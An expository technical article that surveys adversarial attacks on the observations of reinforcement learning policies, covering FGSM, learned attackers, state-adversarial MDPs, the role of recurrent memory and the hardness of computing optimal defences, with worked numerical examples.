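# Adversarial robustness of reinforcement learning policies under partial observability

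## What it means to attack what a policy observes

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a sequence of decisions. The program acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the program to increase the total reward. The resulting rule for choosing actions from observations is called a policy. A policy is adversarially robust to the extent that it keeps performing well while someone deliberately interferes with it. Researchers have mostly studied small changes to what the policy observes, such as a few altered pixels or a slightly wrong speed reading. Under such an attack, the policy can no longer observe the true state of its surroundings, so its task becomes partially observable. In partially observable tasks, remembering earlier observations often helps.

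### States, rewards and values

The task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the environment is in some state s. The agent, the program that acts, picks an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, the state consists of the positions of the paddles and the position and velocity of the ball, the actions move a paddle, and the agent receives a reward when either player wins a point.

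What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a point won ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 of a point won immediately. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions of two functions used throughout the field. The value function V(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

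The Q-function can also measure the damage an attack does. If an attacker tricks a policy into taking action b instead of a in state s, the damage is Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), assuming the attacker doesn't interfere again. This difference is often close to zero, because at many moments in Pong a wrong paddle movement has little effect on the outcome. The number of actions an attack changes is therefore a poor measure of its damage. A better measure is the return over whole episodes, where an episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

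### Hidden states and memory

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation x instead of the state s. The environment draws x with probability O(x | s). *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) uses the example of a single frame of Pong, which shows the ball's position but not its direction.

An agent in this position can keep a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states given all past observations and actions. After taking action a and observing x′, it updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

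new b(s′) ∝ O(x′ | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Suppose a car stays in either the left or the right lane, and a sensor reports the correct lane 80 per cent of the time, independently at each reading. If both lanes are equally likely at first, one reading of "left" raises the belief in "left" to 80 per cent, and a second raises it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 per cent.

A memoryless policy acts only on the current observation, so it cannot exceed the 80 per cent. A history-dependent policy can use the whole history. In principle it needs to keep only the belief, but computing the belief exactly requires knowing T and O and summing over every possible state, which is infeasible for a video game. Recurrent policies are the practical substitute. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state. At each step it combines the new observation with the previous hidden state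 to produce an action and an updated hidden state. The usual design is the LSTM (long short-term memory), in which learned gates control how much old content is kept and how much new content is added. Training rewards the network only for good actions, so the hidden state may not encode anything close to the true belief.

The distinction between memoryless and history-dependent policies is less clear in practice than in theory. Atari policies usually take the last four frames as one input. Such a policy counts as memoryless even though its input contains four frames of history, which is enough to recover the velocity of a moving ball.

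Four training methods come up repeatedly in the experiments. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the Q-function and then always takes the action with the highest estimate. DRQN (deep recurrent Q-network), which Hausknecht and Stone introduced, is DQN with an LSTM replacing the first layer after the image-processing layers. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) handles continuous actions, such as a steering angle, by training one network to output a single action and another to estimate that action's Q-value. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly and limits how much each update can change it. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) lists PPO among the on-policy methods, which learn from runs of the current policy rather than from stored old runs.

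### Computing a small, harmful change

An observation attack replaces the real observation with a false one and leaves the environment untouched. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could show the policy a blank screen. Attacks are therefore limited by a perturbation budget ε, the largest change, in a stated norm, that the attacker may make to one observation. In *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Russo and Proutiere (2019) let the attacker choose any state within distance ε of the true one, usually in Euclidean distance. Image tasks more often use the maximum norm, under which no pixel may change by more than ε.

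The standard cheap way to spend the budget is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, devised for image classifiers. Take a cost J that goes up as the network's output gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ records, for each number in the input x, how fast J rises as that number rises. FGSM discards the sizes, keeps the signs, and moves every input number by the full ε in the harmful direction:

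perturbation = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Suppose the observation is (0.50, −0.20, 0.10), the budget is ε = 0.05 in the maximum norm, and the gradient at that point is (2.0, −0.5, 0.1). The signs of the gradient are (+1, −1, +1), so the perturbation is (0.05, −0.05, 0.05) and the policy receives (0.55, −0.25, 0.15). If J were exactly linear, it would rise by 0.05 × (2.0 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.13, and no other perturbation within the budget could raise it more. Random noise of the same size would not change J on average, because its harmful increases and harmless decreases would cancel.

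The rise grows with the number of inputs, even when the change to each input, ε, stays the same. With n inputs and an average gradient size of m, the rise is ε · m · n. It is only 0.13 in this example, but an Atari policy that takes four frames of 84 by 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs.

The choice of norm affects both the perturbation and its predicted effect. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), which first applied FGSM to Atari policies, also derives versions for the Euclidean norm and for the ℓ₁ norm, which limits the sum of all the changes. It sets the budget in each norm to the size of the largest change the maximum-norm attack can make. On the three-number observation, the Euclidean version gives a perturbation of about (0.084, −0.021, 0.004) and a predicted rise of 0.18. The ℓ₁ version applies its full budget of 0.15 to the first number,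 for a predicted rise of 0.30. All three attacks have "ε = 0.05", so quoting ε without the norm is close to meaningless.

On classifiers, FGSM measures J against the correct label, which a policy doesn't have. Huang and colleagues therefore treated the policy's preferred action as correct and let J measure how far its action probabilities fall short of certainty on that action. A DQN policy, however, outputs a single action without probabilities, and a tiny change to the input almost never alters that action, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues converted the Q-values into probabilities solely to compute the attack, and the DQN policies then proved more vulnerable than the others they tested. An attacker who relied on the zero gradient would have wrongly concluded that those policies were invulnerable. This kind of apparent robustness, in which damaging perturbations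 exist but the gradients don't lead the attacker to them, is called gradient masking.

It is not fully settled why FGSM works as well as it does. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, and they listed LSTMs among the networks designed to behave this way, so their account gives no reason to expect recurrent networks to be exempt. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption and found that an image and its FGSM counterpart do not lie in the same linear region of the network, and that the network bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. Since the attack still succeeds, the original explanation looks wrong, or at least incomplete.

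FGSM has another limitation in sequential tasks: it targets the current action and ignores that action's later effects. For this reason, Russo and Proutiere regard gradient attacks as a first-order approximation of the best possible attack. The alternative is to train an attacker by reinforcement learning. Its actions are perturbations within the budget, and its reward is the negative of the reward received by the victim, the policy under attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, point out that such an attacker does not need the victim's gradients. It only has to run the victim many times and observe the results.

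This complicates the common distinction between white-box and black-box attacks. For Huang and colleagues, a white-box attacker has the victim's network, including its architecture and weights. Their black-box attacker lacks the weights and, in a harder variant, does not know the training algorithm either. It trains its own policy, computes perturbations against that policy, and relies on them transferring to the victim. For Russo and Proutiere, a white-box attacker knows the policy and the environment's dynamics and rewards, while a black-box attacker knows none of these and learns from watching states and rewards. Less access in Huang and colleagues' sense meant a weaker attack, but learned attackers without the weights can do more damage than gradient attacks that have them.

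### Other things an attacker could change

An attacker can interfere with the loop between agent and environment at four points, one of which is the agent's observations. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists all four, with examples involving a self-driving car.

| Attack on | What the attacker replaces | What the replacement directly affects | Example |
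|---|---|---|---|
| State | The true state of the environment | Observation, reward and next state | Moving a nearby vehicle |
| Observation | What the policy receives | The policy's choice of action | Shifting the GPS reading |
| Action | The action that reaches the environment | Reward and next state | Adding a few degrees to the steering angle |
| Reward | The reward that the agent receives | The reward signal alone | Reporting a crash as a success |

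The subject here is attacks on trained policies, chiefly attacks on their observations. Reward attacks are mostly out of scope because a trained policy does not normally use its reward, so falsifying the reward does not change its behaviour. During training, however, false rewards can teach an agent almost anything. Some of the literature on "robust reinforcement learning" is also out of scope because it concerns robustness to changes in the environment's dynamics, such as a heavier robot or a slipperier floor.

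An observation attack can do harm only through the policy's own decisions, so it looks like the mildest attack in the table. Schott and colleagues make the stronger claim that a false observation at one step affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the action at that step. This is true of the memoryless policies for which they write out their formalism, but not of recurrent policies in general. Memory gives a recurrent policy more evidence to work with, but a false observation that leaves the current action unchanged can still enter the hidden state and spoil an action fifty steps later.

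The attacker can also be an opponent in the same environment. For example, one simulated player can learn to move in odd ways that make another fall over. The victim observes its opponent accurately, since nobody has tampered with its sensors, but what it observes is unlike anything it met in training. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, accordingly lists the opponent as a separate attack surface. Such an attacker is limited only by the moves the game allows, not by ε. As Zhang and colleagues note, an agent training against a fixed opponent of this kind still faces an MDP, whereas one training against a fixed observation attacker faces a POMDP.

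### Where the partial observability comes from

Some tasks hide part of the state even without an attacker. A single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving, and a GPS receiver with ordinary noise doesn't give an exact position. Stacking frames often solves this problem. Hausknecht and Stone found that none of the 49 games used in the original DQN work remained partially observable given the last four frames. For a four-frame policy on those games, any partial observability during an attack therefore comes from the attacker. A recurrent policy that receives one frame at a time needs its memory to play even when there is no attack. Experiments that compare the two policies have to separate the partial observability already in the task from what the attacker adds. Otherwise, they end up crediting memory with resistance to attack when it has only helped the policy infer the ball's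 direction.

There is decent evidence that memory helps when observations are lost at random. Hausknecht and Stone trained DQN and its recurrent variant, DRQN, on nine normal Atari games, then tested them on versions in which the screen went blank at random. Both lost a good deal of their score, but DRQN kept more of it at every level of flicker. An attacker, unlike random flicker, picks the frames where a blank will hurt most.

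Suppose the car is in the right lane and an attacker makes the lane sensor report "left" every time. A driver without memory is 80 per cent sure of the wrong lane. A driver who remembers two readings is 94 per cent sure of it, and one who remembers ten is almost certain. The belief update goes wrong because it relies on observation probabilities that the attacker has changed. If the driver had trained against this attacker, the history would have been useful, since a sensor that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. The value of memory under attack therefore seems to depend on whether the policy has learned to expect the attack, and an attacker who can change strategy after the policy is fixed may remove that value.

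Russo and Proutiere claim that recurrent policies resist attacks better. But apparent robustness can depend heavily on how it is tested, as *ARB4WM* notes from the history of defences for image classifiers, and gradients through a recurrent network could plausibly mislead an attacker. Memory may therefore make a policy robust, or only harder to attack with gradients. If it makes the policy robust, a recurrent policy should keep its advantage against a learned attacker that never uses a gradient. If it only obstructs gradients, the advantage should appear under FGSM but shrink or vanish once such an attacker has had enough time to train.

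## Theory: how a fixed attacker makes the task partially observable

The theory of observation attacks is simplest when either the attacker or the victim is fixed. If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker has an ordinary sequential task, which it can solve by reinforcement learning. If the attacker is fixed, the victim has a POMDP, in which memory can help. But the victim's memory also makes the attacker's task harder, and tests with a learned attacker that ignores this memory may underestimate the damage an attack can do.

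### The attacker's task when the policy is fixed

Suppose the victim is memoryless, and let π(a | s) be the probability that it chooses action a when it observes s. In the model of Russo and Proutiere, the attacker sees the true state s and reports a state s̄ from the allowed set. The victim sees only s̄ and draws its action from π(a | s̄). The environment then moves on from s. Summing over the actions the victim might take gives the probability of each next state:

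T̄(s′ | s, s̄) = Σₐ π(a | s̄) T(s′ | s, a)

The attacker's reward is, as before, the victim's expected reward with the sign reversed:

r̄(s, s̄) = −Σₐ π(a | s̄) r(s, a)

Both formulas depend only on the true state and the false one, so the attacker faces an MDP. The MDP's states are the true states, its actions are the false states the attacker can report, and the victim is part of the environment. The same model covers other goals, such as making a motor waste energy, where the attacker's reward could be proportional to a², the energy the victim spends. By the standard theory of finite MDPs, some fixed rule χ, which assigns one false state to each true state, does at least as much damage as any other attack, including those that use memory or randomness.

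Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, reached the same result through what they call a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). This is an MDP with one addition, a set B(s) of the states that the attacker may report when the true state is s. They showed that the victim's value under the worst possible attack, Ṽ, satisfies

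Ṽ(s) = min over s̄ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s̄) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Ṽ(s′) ]

This is the usual equation for the value of a policy, except for the minimum and the use of s̄ in place of s. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side, from any starting guess, converges to the exact worst-case value. For a small task, one can therefore calculate how robust a memoryless policy is and be certain that no stronger attack exists.

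Their example has three states and two actions, which amount to staying put and moving on. The agent earns 1 for moving on from the first state or staying in the second or third, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the best policy earns 1 at every step, for a return of 100. An attacker who can report any state reports the second when the agent is in the first, and the first when the agent is in the second or third. The agent then chooses the unrewarded action at every step, so its return is 0. A policy that picks actions at random has a return of 50 with or without the attack, because its actions don't depend on the reported state.

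A single lie in this example is almost harmless. If the agent stays in the first state once, and the attacker then stops, the return falls only from 100 to 99. The total loss comes from repetition, so an attacker has to value each lie on the assumption that more will follow. Russo and Proutiere derived the formula for this. Write π∘χ for the victim's behaviour under attack χ: in state s, it acts as π would in χ(s). The attacker's value Vχ is minus the victim's value under attack, Vπ∘χ. Substituting this into the definition of the attacker's Q-function gives

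Qχ(s, s̄) = r̄(s, s̄) + γ Σₛ′ T̄(s′ | s, s̄) Vχ(s′)

= −Σₐ π(a | s̄) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Vπ∘χ(s′) ]

= −Σₐ π(a | s̄) Qπ∘χ(s, a)

If π is deterministic, only the action π(s̄) remains in the sum:

Qχ(s, s̄) = −Qπ∘χ(s, π(s̄))

The value of a false observation to the attacker depends only on the action it causes the victim to take. In Pong, an attacker can choose among a vast number of altered images, but the paddle has only a few possible movements. The attacker needs to learn which movement does the most harm, and then find an image that produces it. It can also save memory during training by storing the victim's actions instead of the false images, provided it can see those actions.

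The Q-function in the formula is the victim's Q-function under continued attack. Earlier gradient attacks used the victim's ordinary policy or Q-function, which does not account for later attacks. Russo and Proutiere compared the two approaches on a 6 by 6 grid. The agent loses a point per step until it reaches one of two corners, and the attacker can report a position one square off. From most squares, the optimal attack kept the agent from reaching either corner. Under an attack modelled on Huang and colleagues' method, the agent still reached a corner from many of those squares, sometimes after a long detour.

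The same reduction works for an opponent that shares the victim's environment. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) fixes the victim's policy, which turns the opponent's problem into a single-player MDP.

These results assume a powerful attacker. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), which uses the same MDP, states that the attacker knows the environment and the policy, sees the true state, and can interfere at every step. In a large task, the attacker has to learn by trial and error instead and is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. The victim's return against a learned attacker is therefore only an upper bound on its worst-case return, and although a successful attack proves that the policy has a weakness, a failed one doesn't prove that it is robust, since a better-trained attacker might succeed.

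### The victim's task when the attacker is fixed

Now fix the attacker instead, and let χ(s̄ | s) be the probability that it reports s̄ when the true state is s. The victim is then in the position of an agent with a faulty sensor whose errors follow a stable pattern. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proved that this is exactly a POMDP. Its states, actions, rewards and transitions are those of the original task, and its observation probabilities are the attacker's policy:

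O(s̄ | s) = χ(s̄ | s)

For a deterministic attacker, O is 1 for the one state it reports and 0 for every other.

A fixed attacker hides information only when it gives the same report in several different states. If it swaps states one for one, each report still identifies the true state, and a memoryless policy trained against that attacker can learn the mapping. When several states share a report, the victim can't tell them apart from the latest report alone, but it may be able to from the history. For example, an agent that was in the top left corner of a large grid two steps ago cannot now be in the bottom right, whatever the current report is. Memory helps because earlier reports and actions can rule out some of the possible states.

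Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on a grid with traps, where the attacker could shift the reported position by one square. The agent's policy was a table rather than a neural network. It reached its target easily without an attack, but the optimal attack made it run into a trap repeatedly. They then fixed this attacker and gave the resulting POMDP to SARSOP, a program that computes near-optimal policies for small POMDPs. SARSOP produced a finite-state controller, a policy whose memory can take a fixed number of values, in this case eight. The controller earned close to the maximum reward under the same attack.

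Gradient masking can't explain this recovery, because there were no gradients to mask. But the attacker had optimised its false observations against the old policy and could not adapt to the new one. The controller was also built with full knowledge of the attacker, which would have helped even a memoryless policy. To isolate the effect of memory, it would have to be compared with the best memoryless policy against the same attacker. I read the grid example as proof that policies with memory can defeat a known attack, not as a measurement of how much memory helped.

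SARSOP and similar solvers can solve only tasks much smaller than an Atari game, so Zhang and colleagues trained LSTM policies for larger tasks.

The POMDP result applies to a fixed attacker, because a POMDP's observation probabilities are set in advance. In their earlier paper (2020), Zhang and colleagues wrote that a POMDP cannot describe an observation attack, but they were considering a worst-case attacker, who chooses those probabilities in response to the policy. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* before turning to attackers and victims that both adapt.

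A gradient attack on a memoryless policy that has finished training counts as fixed, because the network's weights no longer change and the same state always produces the same perturbation. If the victim is still training, each update to its network changes the gradients, so the perturbation for a given state can change while the victim is learning to respond to it.

The result also supports recurrent policies less strongly than it seems to. Russo and Proutiere argued that an attack induces a POMDP, that POMDPs require memory, and that recurrent policies should therefore resist attacks better. But they trained their DRQN policies without an attacker, to avoid depending on any one attack, so those policies never learned to account for false observations.

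### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state is either L or R and stays the same at each step with probability 0.9. At each step, the attacker flips the report of the state with probability 0.3. The agent has to name the current state, and its answers don't affect what happens next. Both states are equally likely at the start, and the first three reports are L, L and R.

| Report | Belief in L before the report | Belief in L after it | Answer with memory | Answer without memory |
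|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.50 | 0.70 | L | L |
| L | 0.66 | 0.82 | L | L |
| R | 0.76 | 0.57 | L | R |

The last row takes two calculations. The state may have changed since the second report, so the belief first slips from 0.819 to 0.9 × 0.819 + 0.1 × 0.181 = 0.755. The report R has probability 0.3 if the state is L and 0.7 if it is R, so the new belief in L is

0.3 × 0.755 / (0.3 × 0.755 + 0.7 × 0.245) ≈ 0.57

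The agent with memory still answers L. A memoryless agent that follows the latest report answers R, which is right only 43 per cent of the time in this situation.

The advantage of memory is small when averaged over all sequences of reports. The memoryless agent is right 70 per cent of the time at every step. The agent with memory does no better on the first two reports, but reaches 73 per cent on the third and 74 per cent on the fifth. Old reports become less informative because the state keeps changing, and even an endless run of L reports cannot raise the belief above about 0.92. If the state never changed, as in the example of the car that stays in its lane, old reports would remain as informative as new ones, and memory would help far more.

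The value of remembering past reports depends as much on how the attacker behaves as on how the state changes. If the attacker flipped half of all reports at random, they would carry no information about the state, and remembering them would not help.

The agent also has to know the figure of 0.3. An agent trained without an attacker would have learned that reports are always true, so it would be certain of L after the second report and certain of R after the third. It would give the same answers as the memoryless agent, even though it has memory.

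### One model for all four kinds of attack

McMahan and colleagues use what they call a meta-MDP to cover all four kinds of attack, including attacks on tasks where part of the state is already hidden. The meta-MDP divides each time step into four substeps, and at each one the attacker may replace whatever has just appeared.

| Substep | What the attacker knows | What it may replace | What follows |
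|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State s | The state | The environment produces an observation o |
| 2 | s and o | The observation | The victim chooses an action a |
| 3 | s, o and a | The action | The environment produces a reward r |
| 4 | s, o, a and r | The reward | The environment moves to its next state |

The second column is the attacker's state in the meta-MDP. This state contains everything relevant from the current time step, so the attacker can discard it when the next time step begins. The attacker receives its own reward only at the fourth substep. McMahan and colleagues replace γ with its fourth root so that four substeps together discount by γ, as one time step does in the original task. At γ = 0.9, each substep discounts by about 0.974.

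Removing the attacker's choice at a substep rules out the corresponding kind of attack. If only the second choice remains and the environment is fully visible, the model reduces to the attacker's MDP for observation attacks. The substeps also separate the victim's policy from the environment's transitions, which are multiplied together in the formula for T̄, so each substep of the meta-MDP involves only one of them. If both are linear in some set of features, the meta-MDP is linear too, and standard methods for linear problems can compute the best attack.

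McMahan and colleagues tested three of the attacks on a 10 by 10 grid with patches of lava, where the victim lost 20 points each time it entered lava. The attacker could interfere only in two corner regions. Without an attack, the victim's best policy scored 3. The optimal action attack reduced this to −160 and the optimal observation attack to −100. The optimal state attack was the mildest of the three, reducing the score only to 0. It moved the victim into lava, but the victim could see where it was and left immediately, whereas a victim given false observations kept walking in.

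### When the victim has a memory

A recurrent victim first updates its hidden state from h to h′ = f(h, s̄), and then draws its action from π(a | h′). The true state and the false report therefore no longer determine what is likely to happen next. The attacker has an MDP only if its state includes h:

T̄(s′, h′ | s, h, s̄) = Σₐ π(a | h′) T(s′ | s, a), where h′ = f(h, s̄)

Suppose that the hidden state of the agent with memory from the worked example is its belief, that the true state is L throughout, and that the attacker now chooses when to lie. If the first two reports are both L, a false R leaves the agent's belief in L at 0.57, and the lie fails. If the first two reports are R and then L, the same false R lowers the belief to 0.33, and the lie succeeds. An attacker who sees only the true state cannot tell these two cases apart.

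A lie that fails to change the agent's action can still help a later lie succeed, because it lowers the agent's belief. If the attacker follows L, L, R with another R, the belief falls to 0.35 and the agent answers R. If the third report had been an honest L, the R at the fourth step would have left the belief at 0.64, and the agent would still have answered L. Two reports that cause the same action can therefore differ in value to the attacker, even though they would be worth the same against a memoryless victim, and the identity for Qχ no longer holds in its simple form. An attacker free to lie at every step could report R each time, so the hidden state matters only to an attacker that must limit how often it lies, or whose budget rules out some lies.

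McMahan and colleagues extend the meta-MDP to such victims by adding the victim's memory m to each of the attacker's states. False observations enter m, and so do falsified rewards if the victim remembers rewards. In that case, reward attacks can affect even a trained policy.

They show that the enlarged problem is still solvable in time polynomial in the size of the policy. This result is of limited use to the attacker because the policy's size is that of a table listing every possible memory. An agent that remembers ten reports of L or R has 1,024 possible memories. An LSTM's hidden state is a list of real numbers, for which no such table is practical, so the attacker has to approximate.

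Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, likewise include the victim's whole history of observations and actions in the attacker's state, because their victims use that history to detect attacks. The victim's task becomes a POMDP with infinitely many states, since the attacker's behaviour depends on a history that can grow without limit. In one of its problems, by contrast, *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) considers only attacks that do not depend on the controller's memory, and studies how far they can shift the observation probabilities before a finite-state controller loses too much value. This is a sensible model of a worn sensor, but an attacker who tracks the memory could do more harm.

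An attacker that cannot see h also faces a POMDP, in which the victim's memory is hidden. It is still in a better position than the victim, because it wrote the false reports itself and an LSTM computes its hidden state from its inputs by a fixed rule. The attacker needs a memory, but if it has been present since the start of the episode and remembers every input the victim received, it has enough information to determine h, at least in principle.

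Russo and Proutiere define an attack as a function of the true state alone, and they used such attacks against both DQN and DRQN. An attack of this form can be optimal against a memoryless DQN policy, but against DRQN it is in general only the best attack that ignores the victim's memory. The proof by Zhang and colleagues that a learned attacker can find the worst case also assumes a victim without memory. A gradient attack with access to the network has an advantage against victims with memory, because the gradient at each step depends on the current hidden state.

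A recurrent policy could therefore do well against a learned attacker without being robust or masking gradients, only because the attacker could not track the policy's hidden state. To rule this out, an experiment has to give the attacker either that hidden state or a recurrent network of its own, and enough training to use it.

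## Theory and exact computation when attacker and policy both adapt

A POMDP describes an attacker who keeps to one rule, but an attacker may change its rule after learning how the agent behaves. In the worked example, the agent with memory expects 30 per cent of reports to be false, and its fifth answer is right 74 per cent of the time. If the attacker finds this out and flips 70 per cent of the reports instead, the effect is the same as flipping 30 per cent and then exchanging L and R in every report. The agent is now right as often as it used to be wrong, which is 26 per cent of the time on the fifth answer. A memoryless agent that repeats the latest report drops from 70 to 30 per cent. An agent that ignores the reports and guesses stays at 50 per cent whatever the attacker does.

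The agent with memory was optimal for its POMDP but ends up the worst of the three agents. If an attacker adapts to the finished policy, the model has to let both the attacker and the agent choose their strategies.

### The SA-MDP as a zero-sum game

With both sides free to choose, the SA-MDP is a zero-sum game, one in which whatever one player gains the other loses. The agent chooses a policy π. The attacker chooses an attack χ that reports only states in the allowed set B(s). Let b be the probability distribution of the starting state, and V(b; π, χ) the agent's expected return. The agent wants the policy with the best worst case:

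max over π of min over χ of V(b; π, χ)

In this formulation, the agent commits to a policy and the attacker then responds. McMahan and colleagues argue that a defender should always plan this way rather than against a particular known attack. An attacker could lie about its method to lure the agent into a bad policy, and even if it were truthful, the next attacker might use a different method.

For a fixed memoryless policy, the worst-case equation for Ṽ given earlier solves the inner minimisation exactly. In an ordinary MDP, one can also find the best policy from a similar equation by replacing the average over actions with a maximum and solving for each state separately. That doesn't work here because the agent chooses an action for each report, not for each state. If the attacker can report "R" in both L and R, the agent's policy for "R" applies in both states, so a change that helps in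 one may hurt in the other.

### No policy is best from every starting state

Every finite MDP has a policy that is best from all starting states at once, and this policy needs neither memory nor randomness. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues showed that an SA-MDP may have no such policy. Their counterexample is the three-state task described earlier, in which the agent earns 1 for moving on from the first state or for staying in the second or third, and the attacker can report any state at any time. Two policies that ignore the reports guarantee these returns at γ = 0.99:

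| Policy | Starting in the first state | Starting in the second or third |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 |
| Stay or move on at random | 50 | 50 |

A policy that is best from every starting state must guarantee at least 50 from the first state and 100 from the other two. To guarantee 100 from the third state, the agent must always stay there. But the attacker can make the third state look like any other, so a memoryless agent would have to stay after every report, and would then earn nothing from the first state. No deterministic memoryless policy in this task guarantees as much as the random one from all three states.

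Zhang and colleagues left open whether memory would solve the problem. In September 2026, Kaplowitz and colleagues used the same task to prove that it doesn't. Suppose that a policy with memory guarantees 100 from the third state and more than 0 from the first. If the agent starts in the first state and the attacker tells the truth, the agent receives the report "first" for as long as it stays. To earn anything, it must at some step move on with a probability above zero. Now suppose that the agent starts in the third state and the attacker reports "first" every time. The agent's memory contains only the reports and its own actions, so it can't distinguish this case from the previous one, and it moves on at the same step with the same probability. Moving on from the third state earns nothing, so the agent's expected return is below 100, which contradicts the assumption.

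The problem goes away if the agent knows where it starts. From the first state, it can move on once and then stay for ever, ignoring every report, and no attacker can stop it from earning the full 100. From the third state, it can stay from the beginning. A single policy can't do both, so Kaplowitz and colleagues fix the distribution of the starting state before looking for a solution.

With that distribution fixed, they proved that a best policy with memory always exists and that the best policies are exactly those that occur in a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. For a task with a finite number of steps, both results follow from von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which the highest return the agent can guarantee equals the lowest return to which the attacker can hold it. They also hold for endless tasks with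 discounting, because distant rewards add little to the return. At γ = 0.99, all rewards after the first 459 steps make up less than 1 per cent of the largest possible return.

Therefore, the order in which the two sides commit to their strategies doesn't matter when both have unlimited memory, but it can matter when both are memoryless. One of the exact results below depends on this order.

### The best defence is hard to compute

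An optimal policy may exist but be infeasible to compute. McMahan and colleagues showed that, for a fixed memoryless victim, an attacker can compute its best attack in time polynomial in the size of the task. But they also proved that computing even an approximately optimal defence against observation attacks is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem remains NP-hard if both attacker and defender must be memoryless.

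The proof turns an arbitrary POMDP into a defence problem. With a modest increase in size, one can rewrite any POMDP so that each state s always produces the same observation, o(s). The proof then makes the states fully visible and adds an attacker whose allowed set in state s contains only o(s). The attacker must report o(s), so the agent receives exactly the observations of the original POMDP. An algorithm that computed good defences quickly would therefore also solve POMDPs quickly, and earlier work had shown that solving POMDPs is NP-hard.

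The attacker in this proof makes no decisions, so the difficulty comes entirely from the agent's lack of information. The result also concerns the worst case over all possible tasks, so particular tasks may still have fast solutions.

If the attacker can't change observations and the task is otherwise fully visible, the agent always knows the true state when it acts, which makes the best defence much easier to compute. McMahan and colleagues give two cases that a defender can solve in polynomial time. In one, the attacker's only aim is to minimise the agent's return, and the best defence is a stationary policy, one that doesn't change over time. In the other, the task has a fixed number of steps, and the attacker may have other aims. Both cases require either a finite number of possible rewards or an attacker that doesn't change rewards.

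The method for tasks with a fixed number of steps is backward induction, which starts at the last step and works towards the first. If the attacker changes only actions and wants only to do harm, the value at step h is

Vₕ(s) = max over a, then min over a† in B(s, a), of [ r(s, a†) + Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a†) Vₕ₊₁(s′) ]

Here a† is the action the attacker substitutes for a. For each state and step, a computer only has to try every action and every permitted substitute. This shortcut doesn't work for observation attacks, because the agent would have to choose its action based on a report that several states can share.

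McMahan and colleagues also computed a defence for their lava grid, assuming the agent knew which two corner regions the attacker could reach. The new policy passes between these regions and scores 3 under the strongest attack, the same as the original policy scored with no attack. The result is encouraging but depends on the grid's layout, because there happened to be a short route outside the attacker's reach, so the agent didn't need to work out the truth from false reports.

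Where no such route exists, one alternative to solving the game is to limit how much any false report can change the agent's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a bound on the resulting loss for a memoryless policy:

loss in return ≤ 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · Rmax · D

Rmax is the largest reward in absolute value. D measures how far an allowed false report can shift the policy's action probabilities, from 0 for no change to 1 for a completely different set of actions. At γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, the factor multiplying D is about 19,800. In a task like the three-state example, where the return lies between 0 and 100, the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.005. Zhang and colleagues used the bound mainly to justify a training penalty on D, and it is too loose to be useful for much else.

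### Turning the contest into a game that a computer can solve

McMahan and colleagues pointed out that any solver for zero-sum, turn-based games with hidden information would also find the best defence. For observation attacks, Kaplowitz and colleagues developed a method that converts the SA-MDP into a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, in which one player sees everything and the other sees only observations. A solver for such games already existed, but it requires both players to move at the same time, whereas in an SA-MDP the attacker reports first and the agent then acts.

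The conversion divides each time step into two stages and gives one player a meaningless move in each:

| Stage | Attacker's move | Agent's move | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chooses a report from B(s) | A single move with no effect | The agent receives the report, and the game enters a copy of state s |
| 2 | A single move with no effect | Chooses an action | The agent earns its reward, and the environment moves to the next state |

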